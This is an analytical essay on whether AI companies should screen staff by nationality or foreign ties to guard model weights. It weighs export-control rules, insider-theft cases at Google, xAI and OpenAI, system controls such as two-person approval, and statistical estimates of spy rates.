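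These hiring numbers are evidence that the companies take spying more seriously than they used to, but they are weak evidence about vetting, because they don't separate people who screen staff from those who track outside hackers or protect executives. If all of Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 did nothing but review contacts, the company could examine several hundred people closely, but it could not investigate its whole workforce to the standard of a Top Secret clearance.

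### Ties that form after hiring

Two cases in the autumn of 2026 involved contacts that a hiring interview might not have revealed. The Justice Department alleged that an OpenAI engineer, whom the FBI arrested in October, had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. According to Ma, Nvidia's board does not think the affair compromised company secrets, and China has denied any espionage.

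A contacts test copied from section 126.18 would probably not have flagged the engineer for his Saudi ties, because ITAR's list of restricted countries does not include Saudi Arabia. The SL5 draft's rule on reporting foreign contacts has no such list, so it could cover him if he held a job at level 3 or above. But the rule works only if the employee reports the contact, and someone planning a theft will not. Reporting rules are more useful with honest employees, who may mention a strange approach before it turns into pressure.

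Huang's case also raises the question of who would vet the chief executive. A vetting scheme that excludes executives leaves out some of the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to cultivate. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may begin with a business introduction or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer objects, he said, the executive may be too attached to listen. He recommends giving other people in the company a way to intervene.

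### Can a company judge foreign ties?

Even a critic who accepts all of this may doubt that a private employer can do it. An employee's uncle might work for a trading firm that is a front for an intelligence service, and nothing the employer can lawfully look up would show it. *AI Security Priorities* lists personnel vetting among the matters that companies and government need to work on together, and Gekker and colleagues explain that AI companies face state threats that no company can deal with alone.

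*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are difficult to catch. It still proposes that companies summarise their background checks for high-risk roles and report any security violations by staff. It would count a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough and deterrence strong. However, a company with poor checks would also flag few people. To test its checks, a company could include a few fictitious applicants with planted warning signs and count how many its reviewers notice.

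Defenders of vetting can reply that the company can treat a relative it cannot check as a security risk and keep the employee away from the weights, without deciding whether the uncle is a spy. This works as long as few research jobs need direct access to the weights.

### Family abroad and the return of the nationality test

A contacts test may also work like a nationality test. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and moved to California at 25 will usually have parents, friends and perhaps an inherited flat in China, while few people who grew up in Ohio have such ties there. If the company counts each tie against the person, most of the staff it turns away will be Chinese, even if it never checks nationality.

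Section 126.18 supports this objection more than its reputation suggests. Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but under the eCFR text, anyone with substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, "shall be presumed to raise a risk of diversion". Only the State Department can set the presumption aside. Continuing contact with a country's nationals counts as substantive, so on a literal reading, a weekly call to a mother in Shanghai or sharing an office with a Chinese colleague would trigger the presumption.

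The contacts test is also a fallback. It applies where local law prevents an employer from using a separate exemption in Section 126.18 for employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. Employees under that exemption need no contacts review, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement unless their employer is already bound by one of the licensed agreements. The State Department thus kept sorting employees by nationality wherever other countries allowed it, which makes the section an awkward model for a policy of looking past nationality.

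The State Department's explanation of the rule is less strict than the text. The department wrote that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family relationships that pose no risk of diversion. Contact with a government official would get closer scrutiny, whether or not the official was a relative. Travel to a restricted country would not automatically disqualify an employee, who would have to disclose it fully for the employer to assess case by case. Under this approach, the engineer born in Shanghai could visit his parents, both retired teachers, every year and keep his access. If his father worked for a ministry, the company would have to examine his case more closely.

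An AI company could adopt the explanation without the presumption, because section 126.18 doesn't bind it. Its review would then pass the engineer from Ohio and question the one born in Shanghai, the opposite of what a nationality rule does. Both rules would flag the many Chinese researchers who do have family in China, but a ban would end their access, whereas a review could confirm it. How much that difference matters in practice depends on how often reviewers approve access, which companies could show by publishing the share of people who keep it after a review.

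### Advice that the employee never sees

Government help would give companies better information but make the process less fair to the employee. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate it concerns. He was criticising a California background-report law that can require such disclosure. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

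An engineer who lost access in this way would not know what to dispute. The agency might have confused her with someone of the same name, or misread a payment from her grandmother as a salary. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the clearance system's written reasons and hearings, and it includes the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

Supporters can answer that the agency only advises and the company decides. They can add that the engineer keeps her job and loses access to only one system, a smaller harm than losing a clearance that a whole career depends on. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because telling a real spy what the government knows could expose a source.

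The claim that the company decides is the weakest of these answers. An AI company needs the government's goodwill to export its models and to sell to agencies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had cited Anthropic's Chinese employees as a security risk, now sits on the president's AI task force. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Under those conditions, few companies would overrule a recommendation about one engineer. Outsiders also could not easily tell what cooperation requires, because in mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for AI models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

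Agencies could protect their sources and still let the engineer respond to the concern. They could tell her its general nature, such as an undisclosed payment or contact with an official, and have someone outside the original decision review her reply with access to the full file. A few spies would learn that the government had noticed them. But spies are rare, so most people who received such a notice would probably be innocent, and some could correct the mistake with evidence such as a bank statement.

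## The case against sorting staff by origin

A review of foreign ties mostly affects Chinese researchers, even at a company that doesn't consider nationality. Some critics conclude that companies should stop sorting staff by origin in any form and protect their systems instead. Their reasons vary among security, fairness and competition with China. These arguments are independent and have different weaknesses.

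### Security: controls that bind everyone

AI companies have recently lost information in several ways that did not require a foreign employee. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) described a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts to question its models over 16 million times, and it judged that the firms were trying to train rival models on the answers.

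Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, also mentioned a Chinese national at Google. A court convicted him in January 2026 of taking many confidential files, a large share of them about AI chips. A nationality rule would have stopped him, but a limit on bulk copying might have too, and that limit would also stop an American engineer who tried to steal files to pay gambling debts.

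Critics have fairly ordinary controls in mind. A company gives employees access only to what they need for their current task, and withdraws it when the task ends. Two people must approve a dangerous action, such as moving weights off a guarded server. The company logs who opened, ran or copied what, and keeps the logs where those employees can't edit them. It also limits how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. Under a hypothetical limit of ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 300 days to copy three terabytes, and each day's copying would appear in the logs.

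A two-person rule can make up for a lot of uncertainty about who is trustworthy. Suppose 30 people have access to the weights, and each independently has a chance *p* of becoming willing to steal them in a given year. If one person can copy the weights alone, the company is at risk when at least one of the 30 becomes willing to steal them. If copying takes two people, at least two must become willing, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> − 30*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>29</sup>.

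| Chance that each person turns in a year | Danger if one can act alone | Danger if two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 26% | 3.6% |

In this invented example, a company whose staff are ten times as likely to steal is almost as safe with a two-person rule as the other company is without one. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit a second, and a thief may persuade a careless colleague to approve a request without reading it. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that any two thieves among the 30 would find each other, which is far from certain.

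This is a good argument for fixing the controls first. It doesn't show that origin is irrelevant to risk, and a company could adopt every control on the list and still exclude some nationalities. But the company would gain less from excluding them once the controls were in place, so the case for exclusion is weakest at the companies with the best security.

### Fairness: a birthplace nobody chose

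The fairness argument would apply even if nationality predicted theft quite well. Suppose each Chinese national at a company had a 1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. A rule that excluded them all would exclude 99 innocent people for every thief, because of a fact about their birth or their parents. Their colleagues would benefit from the added security without giving up anything.

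Asian American organisations have made this argument mostly about prosecutions, universities and visas, so applying it to AI companies is an extrapolation. In May 2025 the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) objected to Secretary of State Marco Rubio's announced plan to revoke Chinese students' visas because it targeted people by national origin and field of study. Later, 82 civil-rights and Asian American groups asked lawmakers to remove spending-bill language that they said would revive the China Initiative, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Representative Khanna and CAPAC Chair Meng Deliver Letter to Interim National Science*.

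The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage. John Yang, who heads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told a House committee in June 2026 that prosecutors had drifted from pursuing Chinese agents to pursuing scientists with some "nexus to China". *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) cites an analysis of 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned scientists who had not disclosed their ties on forms.

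Yang also describes the case of Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service. She sent publicly available information to a former classmate in China and referred him to a colleague for more, and the colleague reported her. When investigators asked when she had last seen the classmate, she answered, "I think 2011". She had last seen him in 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement, among other things. They later dropped all the charges, but the Commerce Department still moved to dismiss her. In 2018 a federal board ruled that she should get her job back.

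Yang accepts that Chinese espionage is real. He wants investigators to have specific evidence of a person's conduct before they open a case, and he wants agencies to report how many cases they open, how many they close without charges and how many they win. An AI company could similarly investigate an employee only after a suspicious act, such as an unexplained attempt to copy weights, and publish how many times it investigated and found nothing.

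Limiting access is less serious than prosecution. A company that keeps an engineer away from one server has not accused her of a crime, and it has to act before any theft, when there may be no conduct to judge. Most people also accept that governments treat citizens and non-citizens differently in many ways, including in who can vote. The fairness argument is therefore strongest when applying a control to all staff would give about the same protection, because the company would then be excluding some people only to save the rest some inconvenience.

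### Strategy: helping the rival

The strategic argument rests on American interests and doesn't depend on a concern for fairness. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, calls the contest with China "a competition for talent" in the forum's *AASF Briefs House Select Committee Staff for Hearing on CCP Economic Espionage* (2026). She argues that overly broad investigations drive researchers away without making the country safer.

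Some people who worry about Chinese spying also see drawbacks in sorting staff by origin. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that China tempts or coerces AI researchers, and that American policies that repelled talent had helped China. In *spy mania!*, published in the newsletter jasmi.news in early 2025, the journalist Jasmine Sun assumes there are Chinese and Russian spies in Silicon Valley. She still calls nationality "an extremely blunt tool" and says that some teams at AI companies have no members with US passports. She adds that workers whom the United States pushes out will end up helping foreign companies without any theft.

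The argument that excluding Chinese researchers could help China's AI labs is much stronger for current staff than for future hires. A researcher who loses her job at OpenAI after four years can take what she knows of its methods to Beijing, even if she never copied a file. Someone OpenAI never employed may also do good work there, but without that knowledge. Excluding current staff could therefore cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent.

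Many of those who left might go to London or Toronto instead, and some would stay in the United States and do other work. The argument also depends on how many would leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) presents data suggesting that the United States still appeals to these researchers.

### Brundage and Zhang on coercion

In June 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and Susan Zhang, an AI researcher who helped build Meta's OPT language models, debated in public posts how seriously to take the danger that a foreign state will coerce AI companies' foreign employees. They agreed that discriminating against those employees is counterproductive.

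Their disagreement about how common coercion is matters less for model weights than it might seem. If no employee can copy the weights alone, a state gains little by threatening one employee's parents, and it has less reason to try if it knows this. Strict controls thus protect the employee as well as the company, because she can truthfully say that she is unable to do what the state wants. The case for these controls is stronger if coercion is common, but someone who thinks it is rare can still want them to guard against employees who would steal the weights for money.

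Coercion is a particular risk for what employees know, since a state can demand whatever they remember. If coercion is common, a company needs to learn of threats early, and usually only the employee can report them. She is unlikely to report them if she expects to lose her job for having relatives in China. A company could promise that anyone who reports an approach will keep their pay and position, even if it has to change their access temporarily. A rule that treats every Chinese employee as a suspect would make that promise hard to believe.

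If coercion is rare, the same promise costs almost nothing because few people will use it. Either way, some frightened employees will keep quiet.

### Mulligan's faster path to citizenship

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's first head of national security policy and partnerships, called in April for a faster path to citizenship for foreign staff, Dwoskin and colleagues reported. She had previously spent nearly 20 years in government, including at the Defense and Justice departments, according to UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026).

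A green card would give the engineer raised in Ohio the benefit under export law, and citizenship would add the chance of a security clearance. Granting green cards faster would therefore achieve much of what Mulligan wants.

The green card is also the harder step to speed up. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, but the wait for a green card can be much longer. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) warns that growing waits threaten the country's ability to recruit and keep AI researchers. Annual limits on green cards are set by country of birth. The engineer from Ohio was born in Munich, so she would normally wait in the German queue, while a colleague born in Shanghai would wait in the much longer Chinese one. Immigration law already sorts these workers by origin, and Congress would probably have to change the limits before a faster path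 could help those who wait longest.

Citizenship could affect loyalty as well as legal status. A new American swears allegiance to the United States and gives up allegiance to other states. Article 7 would no longer apply to the engineer, and she would not need a Chinese passport. She could build a life in the United States without worrying that she would lose the right to stay if she lost her job. These changes give her more reason to side with the United States and make it easier to refuse a request from Beijing, but they do not prove that she would do either.

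A faster path would give officials less time to learn about each applicant, and a patient intelligence service could send someone through it. The government could reduce this risk by offering the path only to people who agree to a thorough investigation.

Even citizenship might not end the suspicion. At the House hearing for which Yang wrote testimony, a witness called for the United States to strip 1.5 million Chinese Americans of their citizenship, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum. Few people may share that view, but a Chinese researcher deciding whether to settle in California could reasonably consider it.

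### What researchers carry in their heads

The biggest weakness of controls that apply to all staff is that they protect files much better than knowledge. If a training method can be explained in a sentence, copying limits, logs and second signatures can't stop someone who knows it from telling others. The company can restrict who learns the method, but the more it does so, the less its researchers can help one another.

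Critics of nationality rules reply that this knowledge leaves companies anyway. Toner told the senators that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets with them when they change employers, between countries as well as companies. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI (Axios *AI+*, 2026). Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai. His contract may forbid him to use what he learned at Google, but he still knows it. Sun points out that engineers in Silicon Valley use knowledge from former employers all the time, and credits California's lack of non-compete agreements with making the state so innovative.

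This reply shows that a nationality rule at one company would not keep its methods secret for long. If an idea spreads to five American companies within a year, a foreign state needs a source at only one of them. But when someone moves from Google to OpenAI, the knowledge stays in the United States, which is what matters to people worried about China. A company also knows when someone resigns, and what that person remembers becomes less useful as methods change. An informant who stays can pass on each new method as the company develops it, possibly without anyone noticing.

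Ordinary job changes are a good reason not to expect too much from any restriction on staff, including exclusion, but they don't justify ignoring informants.

### Who runs the controls

Someone also has to grant access, provide the second signature and maintain the logs. An administrator who can do all three alone could let in an accomplice and delete the evidence. The company can reduce this risk by barring whoever grants access from editing the logs and by requiring two people to change the controls, but it still has to choose the people who hold these powers.

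If a company chooses who reads the logs without asking about foreign ties, it may give them to someone whose brother works for a hostile intelligence service. If it asks, it has started vetting its staff, which the strictest version of this position was meant to avoid. Toner openly accepts vetting. She wants companies to have "a scalpel" for identifying individuals who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets, instead of "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", and to monitor those who do have access.

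Someone who rejects sorting by origin can still accept limited vetting. The company would ask every candidate for these few jobs the same questions, about debts and grievances as well as relatives abroad, and would consider safeguards before refusing anyone over the answers. An administrator with parents in Shanghai might keep the job but need a colleague's approval for every change, as might an administrator from Ohio with large debts.

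## How well nationality picks out a disloyal insider

A company that keeps staff of some nationalities away from its model weights assumes that they are more likely than other staff to steal the weights. The best-known insider cases at AI developers involve two Chinese nationals, Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI, and a Saudi national, Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Only Ding has been convicted, and prosecutors have not proved in court that any of the three acted for a foreign state.

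### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files described the chips, network cards and software that let thousands of processors train one large model. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

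At the end of Ding's trial in January 2026, his lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage charge requires a link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also said he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

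Judge Vince Chhabria did not think this was enough, and in August he threw out the seven espionage convictions but kept the seven for theft. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him.

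On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most, which the judge considered too little (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, October, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

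Unless the appeal succeeds, Ding is proven to have stolen Google's designs but not to have acted as an agent of China. Supporters of exclusion can fairly say that this distinction matters more to a court than to Google, because a Chinese supercomputer company built on stolen designs could help China even if no official had asked for it.

Still, the case gives little support to the argument about coercion. Prosecutors described a man who wanted to run a company, not one whose family was under threat. His connections in China probably made the files more valuable to him than to most of his colleagues. If so, his nationality was a rough sign of a business opportunity, which Google could have looked for more directly by checking for outside jobs and start-ups.

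Limiting who could open the files might also have helped. If many of Ding's colleagues had access, an insider of any nationality could have taken much of the same material.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was a senior engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which accused him in 2025 of stealing the "entire code base". No court has decided at trial whether he did.

In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order against Li. A judge can grant such an order on early evidence, before deciding who is right. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Li's lawyer worried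 that complying could incriminate Li in a potential criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had encouraged xAI engineers to bring the code with them. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, but let xAI try again. In a passage quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, she wrote that Li and a second engineer, Fraiture, had moved source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told them to. Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so this was not a finding that either engineer stole anything.

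The judge dismissed the suit for good in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any.

The count of Chinese nationals that Senators Grassley and Banks requested would include Li. But xAI complained that its code was going to a competitor in San Francisco, not to the Chinese government. A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Li out of xAI, but his case is poor evidence for the reason for such a ban.

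### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The Alfozan case has the most detailed allegations of help from a foreign state, but no verdict yet. Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and encrypted its contents.

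Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's account, says that cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. On October 5 he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and allegedly found his wallet and a similar device. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

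He faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

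Most of what is publicly known about his Saudi ties comes from the argument over whether to release him before trial. Prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said the Saudi consulate had offered to help with his bail. On October 19 a magistrate judge ordered him held, citing concern about these ties, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

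Some of this has an innocent explanation. Prosecutors stressed that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defence says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Engineers working abroad also often get job offers from home, and accepting one is not a crime.

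In late November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan was affiliated with the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox and had photographed confidential documents, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If true, these allegations would make the case much more serious than one about a hidden microphone. But the wiretapping charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he worked for a state, so a jury could convict him without deciding whether he did.

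### Which rules would have stopped them

The table shows whether each of the five kinds of rule would have prevented what each man did or allegedly did, assuming that the accusations against Li and Alfozan are true.

| Rule | Ding | Li | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nationals of rival states | Yes | Yes | No, unless the list included Saudi Arabia |
| License access by nationality | Only if he was a foreign person, the files were controlled and officials refused a licence | Same as for Ding | No, because he reportedly has a green card |
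| Require security clearances | Yes, if access to the files required one | Yes, if access to the code required one | Only if everyone in the building needed one |
| Vet by access and ties | Unlikely at hiring, possible later | Unlikely, since the alleged recipient was American | Possible, if OpenAI asked about Saudi contacts |
| Protect the systems | Probably, by blocking uploads to personal accounts | Probably, in the same way | Probably, by keeping him out of the room |

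Excluding staff by nationality would have kept out both Ding and Li. Licensing may not have applied to them, because it is unclear whether either had a green card, which would have exempted them. Even if Ding had needed a licence, an officer reviewing his résumé in 2019 would not have seen his start-up, which did not yet exist.

Neither a ban limited to Chinese nationals nor the ordinary deemed-export rule would have covered Alfozan. Even if he had been on a visa, licensing would have been the wrong tool, because it controls technical information that a company releases to an employee, and OpenAI did not release its executives' conversations to him.

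The last row slightly overstates the value of system controls, because it is easy to name the right control after a theft. Google detected and reported Ding's copying, but by then he had the files. At OpenAI, someone placed a recorder in a room that was supposed to be restricted. It was found about two days later, which is encouraging, but it would have been better to keep the intruder out.

Cases outside AI also include people whom a rule about foreign nationals would miss. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about technology meant to detect missile launches and help fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles described him as a dual citizen of the United States and China. As a U.S. citizen, he needed no deemed-export licence, and a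 ban on Chinese nationals would have covered him only if it applied to dual citizens.

Three cases are also too few to estimate how much riskier Chinese nationals are. Suppose they made up a fifth of the staff with access and were no more likely to steal than anyone else. At least two of three thieves would still be Chinese nationals about 10% of the time, or about 35% of the time if they made up two-fifths of that staff. Both shares are invented because companies have not published the real ones.

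### Larger counts of spies

Researchers have three larger sets of cases, but each was built to answer a different question.

PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre for personnel security, has tracked Americans who spied. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig used public sources to study 209 of them, grouped by the date of their first known offence. Her 2008 study of 173 people found that about a third of those who began spying after 1990 were naturalised citizens, a larger share than in earlier decades, and that more than half had relatives or close friends abroad.

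These figures give some reason to ask about foreign ties. They also show that most of the later spies were Americans from birth, which fits the cases of cleared citizens such as Ames and Hanssen. But PERSEREC studied only Americans, so its data cannot show whether a foreign national is more dangerous than a citizen. The data also lack a comparison group of honest employees, many of whom have relatives abroad too.

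Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, did compare people by origin. His *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied for states or companies in the United States between 1990 and 2019:

| Place of birth | Number of spies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 890 | 60% |
| United States | 583 | 39% |
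| Unknown | 12 | 1% |

The foreign-born share of the population rose from about 8% to about 14% over those years. Investigators therefore identified spies roughly ten times as often per person among the foreign-born as among the native-born. This is the best statistical evidence here for taking origin into account, and it comes from an author with no obvious reason to want this result.

The same data show that spies are rare. The 890 foreign-born spies averaged about 30 a year in a population of tens of millions, or roughly one person in a million each year. The rate at an AI company could be far higher, since its staff have something worth stealing and foreign intelligence services know where they work, but the Cato count doesn't show how much higher.

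The ratio is based on birthplace rather than citizenship, so it puts an engineer who was born in Shanghai but is a US citizen in the same group as a Chinese citizen on a visa. The count includes related offences, such as some illegal exports, as well as spying in the usual sense. Because the ratio covers everyone born abroad, it may be wrong for any one country, and for people who work in AI.

In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), legal scholar Andrew Kim studied a sample of 187 defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He sorted them by surname because court records rarely give ancestry. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 on.

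Kim also found that about one in five defendants with Chinese names was never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with about one in nine of those with Western names. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received average sentences of about 25 months, against 11 months for those with Western names.

Prosecutors may have charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence. Alternatively, these cases may be harder to prove, because the evidence is in China, and may involve more serious thefts. Kim's data cannot fully separate these two explanations. Sorting by surname also cannot distinguish a Chinese citizen from a fourth-generation Chinese American, so the study is more about suspicion of an ethnic group than the risk from a nationality.

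### Why prosecutions reflect where investigators look

These counts include only spies who were caught, so a group's count depends on both how many spies it has and how likely investigators are to catch them.

Suppose two groups of the same size each contain ten thieves. Investigators examine the first group closely and find five of its thieves, but find only one in the second. Someone who read only the public record of those found would think the first group was five times as dangerous.

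In general:

known ratio = true ratio × ratio of detection rates

If investigators were five times as likely to catch a foreign-born spy as a native-born one, Cato's ratio of about ten among known spies would mean a true ratio of about two. If they were equally likely to catch both, the true ratio would be about ten. Nobody knows the detection rates, because calculating them would require knowing how many spies were never caught.

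Investigators may look harder for links to China. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative to find such cases. At a hearing in Ding's case in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The remark was not a finding, and he indicated at the same hearing that he was unlikely to dismiss the charges. Ding was guilty of theft, so a search biased toward China can still find real thieves.

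Counts of prosecutions also leave out thefts that lead only to civil suits. When an engineer takes code to an American rival, the employer may simply sue, as xAI did with Li. If thefts for American firms tend to end in civil suits and thefts for Chinese firms tend to end in criminal court, the criminal record will overstate the Chinese share of all thefts. That would not make the record wrong about the threat from China, which is what most supporters of exclusion care about.

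Known cases could also understate the difference between groups if states mostly recruit their own nationals. An insider who works for a capable intelligence service has training and help, and may be harder to catch than someone like Ding, who used his own cloud account. Companies may keep thefts quiet to protect their reputations.

### A worked example

Even a large difference between groups may help little in picking out individuals. In an invented example, a lab has 4,000 staff, 400 of them from one country. Foreign intelligence services have recruited two insiders, one among the 400 and one among the other 3,600.

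In this example, nationality already matters a great deal. One insider in 400 is nine times the rate of one in 3,600, and that ratio is close to Cato's for people born abroad. Excluding the 400 would still remove 399 innocent people and leave one insider in the lab.

Suppose the lab has a check that catches 80% of disloyal insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 20 innocent people if used on the 400 alone, and about 200 if used on all 4,000.

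The chance that someone the check flags is really an insider follows from Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of insiders among the people checked, *s* is the share of insiders the check catches and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags, then

P(insider | flagged) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For the whole lab, *b* is 2/4,000, so the chance is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.049975), or about 0.8%. For the 400 alone, *b* is 1/400, so the chance is about 3.9%.

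| What the lab does | Innocent people excluded or flagged | Insiders left, on average | Chance that a person it excludes or flags is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the 400 | 399 | 1.0 | 0.25% |
| Checks the 400 only | about 20 | 1.2 | 3.9% |
| Checks everyone | about 200 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Excludes the 400 and checks the rest | about 579 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The third column assumes that the lab removes every insider it flags. That favors the check, because a flag is only a reason to look more closely. But the lab can clear most of the 200 innocent people after talking to them, whereas a flat ban excludes the 399 whatever they say.

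In this example, checking everyone is both more secure and fairer than exclusion. The best case for exclusion is in the last row, where adding it to the check halves the number of insiders left, from 0.4 to 0.2. A lab that thinks one theft would be a catastrophe might want that, even though it would exclude 399 innocent people, only 20 of whom the check would have flagged.

All this depends on a good background check. In the example, using nationality as a test catches 50% of the insiders and flags 10% of the innocent. A background check with the same rates would be no better than checking nationality and would cost much more. The example assumes a background check that catches 80% of insiders and flags 5% of the innocent, which is better than the polygraph's results in the National Research Council's example. No one has shown that a private employer's vetting can achieve the assumed rates.

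### If recruiters favour one group

Exclusion looks better if foreign services recruit mostly from the 400. If both insiders are among them, exclusion removes both, along with 398 innocent people. The check would still miss 0.4 insiders on average.

Let *q* be the share of insiders who belong to the group, and *g* the group's share of all staff. A member of the group is then

(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × ((1 − *g*) / *g*)

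times as likely as anyone else to be an insider. With *g* at 10%, the results are:

| Share of insiders in the group (*q*) | How many times as likely a member is to be an insider | Insiders left after exclusion | Insiders left after checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 36 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 171 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Exclusion catches more insiders than the check only when *q* is above 80%, so members of the group would have to be more than 36 times as likely to be insiders as their colleagues. If the check caught only half of all insiders, the threshold would fall to nine times.

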